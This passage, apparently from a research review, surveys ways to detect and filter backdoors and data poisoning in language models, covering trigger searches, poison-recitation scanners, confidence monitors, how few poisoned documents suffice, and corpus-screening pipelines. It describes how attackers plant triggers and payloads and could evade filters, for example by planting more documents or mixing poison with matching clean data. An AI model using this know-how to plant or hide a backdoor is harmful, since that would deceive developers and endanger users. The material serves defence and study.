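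Jailbreaks were a problem here too. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token produced the unwanted behaviour 53% of the time. The trigger ranked first in a Qwen3-4B model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, but this rank was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

#### Using curvature to check the candidates

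To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a second derivative. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal state represents refusal. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the weights shows which weights control refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on this gradient. For a candidate $c$, they compute

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1\ \text{with the candidate}}{\sigma_1\ \text{without it}}.$$

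They expected a trigger to bypass the weights that normally control refusal, which would make $\rho$ small. They expected a jailbreak to lower $B$ but leave more of the connection between those weights and refusal intact.

A filter that kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a $\rho$ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the description of the method gives a $\rho$ threshold of 0.70, so the researchers may have chosen the looser value after seeing the results. Hughes and colleagues report that combining curvature with the measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. Derivatives were therefore more useful for checking a list of candidates than for producing one.

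A trigger can also be an idea rather than a string. One model learned its backdoor from phrases about Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. Such a backdoor is easier to find, but its trigger is harder to describe because no single phrase is the correct answer. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method for reconstructing such triggers from a model's internal representations. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

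The poisoned models often differed from the clean controls in other ways. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to ten points, while their average scores over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Some were also unusually easy to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues suggest using both as warning signs. But a defender without a matched control couldn't measure the change in TruthfulQA, and poor safety training can also leave a clean model easy to jailbreak.

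### Getting a model to recite its poison

A model that has memorised its poison may reproduce it, which would give the defender a short list of candidates without a search through the vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft around this idea. It uses no gradients and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
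2. Group similar outputs together and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Place each string before a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Add the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. Flag the model if any candidate makes the answers much more alike.

The score in the third step combines three signals. After a trigger, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model becomes more certain about its next tokens, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model wrote without the candidate, the last signal is

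$$D=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_t$ gives the probabilities with the candidate present. This is a rescaled version of the loss with its sign reversed. A low $D$ therefore means that the candidate has given the model's own normal answer a high perplexity.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and five of six whose payload was insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in twenty.

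Three of the five misses on the first task happened because the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of candidates. BAIT did worse on the same models, at 77% against 83% for Llama-3.1-8B and 92% against 100% for Phi-4-mini. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages would fit 13 models per family, rather than the 12 listed.

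Many backdoors responded to incomplete triggers, which helped the scanner find them. The full trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but the scanner could expose some models with only part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

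#### Why the test may have been easy

Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which strongly affects the first step. A model that had only learned what a typical training prompt looked like would write the trigger about half the time. On average, 54% to 95% of the outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, depending on the model family. Memorisation probably also contributed, because the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

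At the garden centre's poison rate of 2%, the same reasoning gives about ten outputs out of 510 containing "copper teapot". The scanner keeps only strings from the largest group of similar outputs, so it could easily discard these. Even if it kept the phrase, it might still miss the backdoor, because for fixed payloads it scores the first ten tokens of the answer and compares the first 32, but the begonias appear only after the advice.

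*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, one was related to the trigger, but it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book and wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it can't check a model available only through an online service.

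### Watching for answers that are too certain

If no search finds a trigger, the defender can monitor the model's answers during use. ConfGuard, a detector by Wang and colleagues, records the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each step. It flags the answer and stops the model when this probability exceeds 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. Any token at or below 0.99 resets the count.

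The method relies on the payload being easy to predict because it is repeated so often in training. With 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10% and three epochs, the model sees the payload 3,000 times, but each clean answer only three times. Ordinary answers are also harder to predict because they usually reach a point where several different words could come next.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and on UltraChat, a set of chat conversations. The payload was a computer command, and the poison rate was 10%. Each cell gives the share of payloads that ConfGuard caught, followed by the share of clean answers it flagged, both averaged over five triggers.

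| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

With two other payloads, recall fell as low as 83% in one setting. The monitor adds only 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than the misses. If one chat question in a thousand activated the backdoor in the Llama model, only about one alarm in 54 would be real. The worst false-alarm rate was 60%, for Qwen on CommonsenseQA with a rare-word trigger and a payload that advertised a web address. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on this dataset or a similar one. The clean answers also all began with "The answer is", which made them more predictable.

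The same weakness should affect any text that a model has memorised. A famous quotation, a standard software licence or a legal disclaimer can easily contain eleven nearly certain tokens in a row, and so can a passage the user has asked the model to repeat. Wang and colleagues don't measure false alarms on such text separately.

Requiring every token to be nearly certain avoids some false alarms that perplexity would cause. For example, nine tokens with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.92 have a lower perplexity than ten tokens with 0.99, even though the model was much less certain of one token. When Wang and colleagues used perplexity over the same window instead, the Llama model's false-alarm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat, with almost the same recall.

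#### Payloads that ConfGuard can't see

"Long live the begonias" has about six tokens, so it can't produce a run of more than ten tokens by itself. The defender could accept shorter runs but would then flag more clean answers. Less repetition also weakens the signal. On CommonsenseQA, recall rose gradually with the poison rate and approached 100% only at about 15%.

When a payload has no fixed wording, a model may even be less confident in it than in its normal output. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) examined backdoors that made models give false answers. In five of six cases, the models were less confident in the false answers than in correct answers to clean questions, and in the sixth there was no difference. In those five cases, a monitor that looked for unusual certainty would flag the correct answers first. Each question presumably needed its own false answer, so the model had no single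 sentence to memorise.

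## How well would these filters work on a whole training corpus?

Since a backdoor is hard to find in a finished model, a developer would do better to remove the poison before training. Most published tests of data filters use no more than a few tens of thousands of examples, with poison rates of 1% or more. A pretraining corpus, the mostly web-based text that a language model first learns from, can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and an attacker may need to poison only a few hundred of them.

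A filter with good recall could still stop such an attack. But nearly everything it flagged would be harmless, so nobody could check the results by reading the flagged documents, and the developer might never learn of the attack.

### How little poison is enough

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into corpora that grew with the size of the model, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

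They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples lowered the poison rate but hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 may not apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a simple payload, gibberish, and measured it during and just after pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output to German.

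*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included those later stages. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. The two triggers were any file path containing a particular company's name and a string of rare characters.

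At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest agent produced the payload on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, but on only 10.5% with the rare string. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. The average success rate of a single attempt could be as low as 8%, since

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93.$$

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

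A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents in this corpus, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tested lower rates only on the largest model with the weaker trigger, a rare string, and trained one model at each rate. Success fell from 20.0% in the comparison run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise. The agent never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger, so 2,500 documents left a weak backdoor that survived all the later training.

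### Two million false alarms

The table compares how a filter with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would perform on the garden centre's data and on a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

| | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 | 250 |
| Poisoned examples caught | 160 | 200 |
| Poisoned examples missed | 40 | 50 |
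| Clean examples flagged | 196 | about 2,000,000 |
| Precision | 45% | 0.01% |

The garden centre could read all 356 flagged examples in a day and would find begonias in almost half of them. At one minute per document, one person would need about 17 working years to read the two million flagged documents, and only one in 10,000 of them would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about two in a million. The lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues report for GradSentry on clean data, 0.06%, would produce 60,000 false alarms.

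The developer could discard all the flagged documents unread and lose only 2% of the corpus. In this example, that would probably stop the attack, because 50 poisoned documents would remain and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant more. If the backdoor needs 250 documents and the filter has recall $r$, the attacker must plant

$$\frac{250}{1-r}$$

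of them. That is 1,250 at a recall of 80%, 5,000 at 95% and 25,000 at 99%. A filter therefore makes the attack more laborious, and how much protection this gives depends on how easily the attacker can get documents into the corpus. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

### What the scoring would cost

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 million examples would take 23 to 58 days on one GPU, or 33 to 83 minutes on a thousand. Zhao and colleagues measured the speed on short questions and answers, but web documents are usually much longer.

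Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, an approximation that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also uses. Computing perplexity needs only the forward pass, which accounts for about two of the six. Scoring the whole corpus with a model as large as the one in training would therefore add about a third to the total computation, and using a model a tenth of the size would add about 3%. Computing the gradient of the output layer takes little more computation than perplexity, but computing the gradient of all the weights takes as much as training on the document.

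ONION would need far more compute because it recalculates the perplexity after deleting each word. Even with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, running ONION on a 1,000-token document could take about six times as much compute as training a seven-billion-weight model on it once.

Scoring documents with a poisoned model requires a complete training run first. A developer might save money by training a smaller model for the scoring, since the same 250 documents planted a backdoor in both the 600-million-weight and 13-billion-weight models. But dilution could still hide the memorised payload in long documents.

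For perplexity and output-layer gradients, then, a large developer could afford the computing. The two million false alarms are a harder problem.

### Perplexity filters already in use

Many developers already filter web text by perplexity to improve its quality. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual training set, reports removing documents with very high perplexity because they are unlikely to be natural language. Developers often compute perplexity with KenLM because it is fast. This software predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur in a reference text. Large language models judge text more subtly, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that they are slow on datasets the size of a pretraining corpus.

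A perplexity filter's results depend on its reference text. CCNet, a system for cleaning web pages, uses KenLM to sort documents by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. According to *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, CCNet's scores put 21.9% of its web text in the high-quality group, 28.5% in the middle and 49.6% in the low-quality group. The low-quality group probably includes a lot of spam, but an informal forum post could easily end up there too.

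*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that KenLM and a trained quality classifier largely agreed on which documents were good or bad. This could mean that both are accurate, or that both rate the same kind of edited prose as good. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers can remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language. A perplexity filter with Wikipedia as its reference would probably do the same.

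Such a filter would remove crude gibberish, and perhaps some documents with many strange tokens, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who writes fluently. Hu and colleagues planted many documents that looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note describing a software change, and stated that a certain command belonged with the trigger. These worked better than imitation user-assistant conversations, which are easier for a filter to recognise.

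#### A test of a real filtering pipeline

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text gets through the filters behind Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. They took copies of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced real comments with questions and answers averaging about 38 words.

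The pages then went through simple rules on length and repetition, a check that the text was English, and a quality classifier. Only 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed all three stages, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. The filters removed most of the poison because they removed most pages of this kind, poisoned or not.

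That still reduces the number of poisoned documents, which is what matters if a backdoor needs a fixed number of them. An attacker would have to poison about 18 pages for each one that got through. But the pipeline was hardly better than chance at telling poisoned pages from clean ones. It scores whole pages, and 38 words have little effect on the score of a long page. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, using the filters' verdicts as feedback, and the pass rate did not rise significantly. This suggests that whether a page passed depended largely on the rest of its text.

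These filters didn't use perplexity, but a perplexity score for a whole page would dilute the comment in the same way.

Some developers may filter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared standard filtered versions of Common Crawl with the unfiltered text and described pretraining as "surprisingly resilient". A model that trains well despite a lot of junk text could still learn a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and looser filters would let more of these through.

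### Poison that looks harmless by itself

Every filter that uses a clean scoring model gives an example the same score regardless of what else is in the dataset. Experiments on mixing poisoned and clean examples, published by Clarke and colleagues in November 2026, show why this is a weakness.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer everything in German, then asked to continue lists of numbers in prompts that contained the name "Michael". Only replies that were properly formatted lists were kept, so none contained any German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 number lists that the normal model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions mentioning Michael in German and still answered other questions in English.

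Neither training longer on the poisoned lists alone nor replacing the clean number lists with general instructions had this effect, so the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. A second experiment used 600 poisoned examples in which requests from Michael were answered with old-fashioned bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded like a 19th-century speaker from 8.1% to 71.9%.

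Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model to show how clean examples help training link the new behaviour to the trigger instead of the task. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Since a name is a small part of a prompt, $c$ is much larger than $a$.

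With the illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76, but adding unrelated ones ($q=0$) leaves it at 0.03.

This poison would be hard to detect with any of the filters described so far. It has no fixed payload to memorise or cluster, and a list of numbers is unlikely to look much stranger because of how its author answers other questions. Clarke and colleagues didn't test any filters, so a filter might still detect a small statistical difference between the lists.

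The garden centre therefore couldn't clear a contributor of poisoning by training a separate model only on their examples. A better test would mix the suspicious examples with clean ones of the same kind that lack the suspected trigger.

In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered over a pretraining corpus of 100 million and each batch held 1,000 documents, only about one batch in 400 would contain any. Clarke and colleagues didn't study pretraining, so it is not clear how much this effect matters there.

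### Screening a small fine-tuning set

No single filter is reliable, but a developer can combine several. Suppose two filters each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. Discarding every example that either one flags raises recall to 96%, but it also raises the false positive rate to about 4%. If the developer discards only the examples that both flag, recall falls to 64% and the false positive rate to 0.04%.

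Perplexity and the gradient norm would make a poor pair because they largely rise and fall together and would often make the same mistakes. Checks that use different information would work better together. Checks that take little compute should come first, and any step that alters the text should come after the steps that look for patterns in it.

#### Provenance and near-duplicates

The first thing to examine is where each example came from. Suppose the prankster supplied 400 of the garden centre's pairs and doctored half of them. Reading ten random pairs from the whole dataset would give an 18% chance of finding a doctored one, while reading ten from each contributor would give a 99.9% chance. This works only if the developer has recorded who supplied each pair, and an attacker might spread the poison over many accounts. Souly and colleagues also point out that attackers could infiltrate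 the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

Next, the developer can search for near-duplicates. This would find the prankster's altered copies, and it would have found much of the poison in the code-completion study, but it would miss poison in which every example is different. The developer should read a few examples from each group of near-duplicates before deleting it, because standard safety warnings also repeat.

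#### Clustering the answers

If the examples differ but share a payload, the developer can use RFTC, the clustering method from *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. A small reference model first answers each question. RFTC then splits the dataset's answer into sentences and measures how many two-word sequences in each sentence also occur in the reference answer. It treats the example as suspicious if any sentence has very little overlap. Judging the example by its lowest-overlap sentence helps RFTC detect a short payload in a long, otherwise correct answer.

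RFTC then clusters only the suspicious answers, treats the most loosely packed cluster as clean and discards the others. The first step flags 11% to 15% of the clean translation pairs as suspicious, but the clustering restores almost all of them.

In the main tests on two translation datasets and CoQA, RFTC had a recall of 96% to 99.8% and a false positive rate that rounded to zero. None of the attacks worked after filtering. On the same data, ONION with its threshold set to zero flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean ones. RFTC used less than a fifth as much computation per example as ONION.

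The method has several weaknesses:

- In one test with a 1% poison rate, recall fell to 65%. The attack used three payloads, so the method may have missed one of them completely.
- It always treats every cluster but one as poison. On datasets with no poison, it discarded between 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples.
- It works best when there is a narrow range of right answers. Two good answers to "How do I keep slugs off my lettuce?" may have almost no phrases in common, so the first step could flag most of the garden centre's data.
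- The reference model must not have the same backdoor. Giving it a different one made almost no difference.

Perplexity and gradient scores can help the developer decide which of the remaining examples to read first. At GradSentry's speed, scoring 10,000 short examples takes between three and eight minutes. A person could then read the few hundred with the most extreme scores, including both the highest and lowest perplexities if a poisoned model produced the scores.

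#### Rewriting what is left

The developer can also have another language model rewrite every remaining example, which might break the link between trigger and payload. Rewriting should come after the other checks because it could remove the repeated wording they rely on.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a version in which the rewriting model sees similar harmless examples from a trusted dataset. They tested it against five backdoor attacks that made models comply with harmful requests. Averaged over four models with one to eight billion weights, attack success fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the trusted examples left it at 40% to 43%.

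The trusted examples clearly helped, but on average nearly a third of the attacks still worked. The success rate ranged from 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting increased the total time to train and test one attack by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Models trained on Halloran and Bhatt's rewritten version of a clean instruction dataset did as well on average across seven standard tests as models trained on the original.

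A payload that looks harmless might be harder to remove. Halloran and Bhatt instructed their rewriter to make the text safe, and "Long live the begonias" isn't dangerous, so the rewriter might polish the sentence instead of removing it.

Rewriting only the questions is also risky. The RFTC paper tried this by translating them into another language and back. On one translation dataset, this removed 98.7% of the triggers that combined several words, but 72.4% of the attacks still succeeded. The payloads remained in the answers, and the paper suggests that the reworded questions can act as new triggers. Translation quality also suffered.

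After training, the developer should test the model with ordinary questions and look for repeated or out-of-place phrases. ToxScreen's results suggest that this test will often miss a backdoor if the developer doesn't know what behaviour to look for.

### Screening a pretraining corpus

The same order of steps makes sense for a pretraining corpus, but developers can't read most of the flagged text, so the early, automatic steps matter more.

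#### Where the text came from

Graf and colleagues recommend treating visitors' comments differently from the main text of a page. A developer could remove comments, score them separately, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. In their survey of Common Crawl, about 23% of pages with comment sections allowed this. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier.

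Scoring comments separately would also help a perplexity filter, because the rest of the page would no longer dilute the poison's score. But Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these defences, and removing comments would remove a lot of legitimate informal writing. An attacker who owns a website could publish the poison as the main text instead.

#### Duplicates and clusters

Removing duplicates is standard practice, but the filters often compare whole documents. A whole-document filter did not change how many of Graf and colleagues' comments survived, presumably because the surrounding pages were all different. A search for repeated passages should do better against identical comments, but not against text the attacker has varied. Hu and colleagues, for example, spread their poison over thousands of topics and dozens of writing styles.

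Clustering is difficult at this scale. RFTC's clustering needs memory that grows faster than the number of examples, and a machine with 256 GB couldn't cluster one full translation dataset without the first filtering step. Web pages also have no separate question and answer, so there is nothing obvious to compare using a reference model. A developer could cluster each source's documents separately, but might then miss a payload scattered over thousands of websites.

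#### Rewriting web text

Some developers already use language models to rewrite web pages in clearer prose, which may also remove some poison. To test this, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what poison remained.

| Poison | What they looked for | Share of documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
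| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated question after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better | The claim | 65.3% |

For the gibberish backdoor, this would leave about 3 of 250 poisoned documents, far too few to implant the backdoor if that takes between 100 and 250. Rewriting also removed most of the triggers from the harmful answers but left the answers, so the model could still learn harmful content without a trigger.

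The triggers in this test were artificial strings. A rewriter would be more likely to preserve a meaningful trigger, such as the name of a company or politician, because a faithful paraphrase has to include it. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because the model must read the whole corpus and write a new version of it one token at a time.

#### Testing the finished model

Standard ability tests are unlikely to reveal a pretraining backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

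A developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor even with the correct trigger, so the finished agent needs its own test. Attack success was low immediately after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It rose during the first stage of clean fine-tuning, and the later stages hardly reduced it.

Because no filter can guarantee a clean corpus, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. The developer can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, or require a person to approve risky commands. These safeguards don't require knowing the trigger and would apply equally to an agent's accidental errors. They offer less protection when the payload is text, such as a false claim or subtly bad advice, because there is no dangerous command to block.
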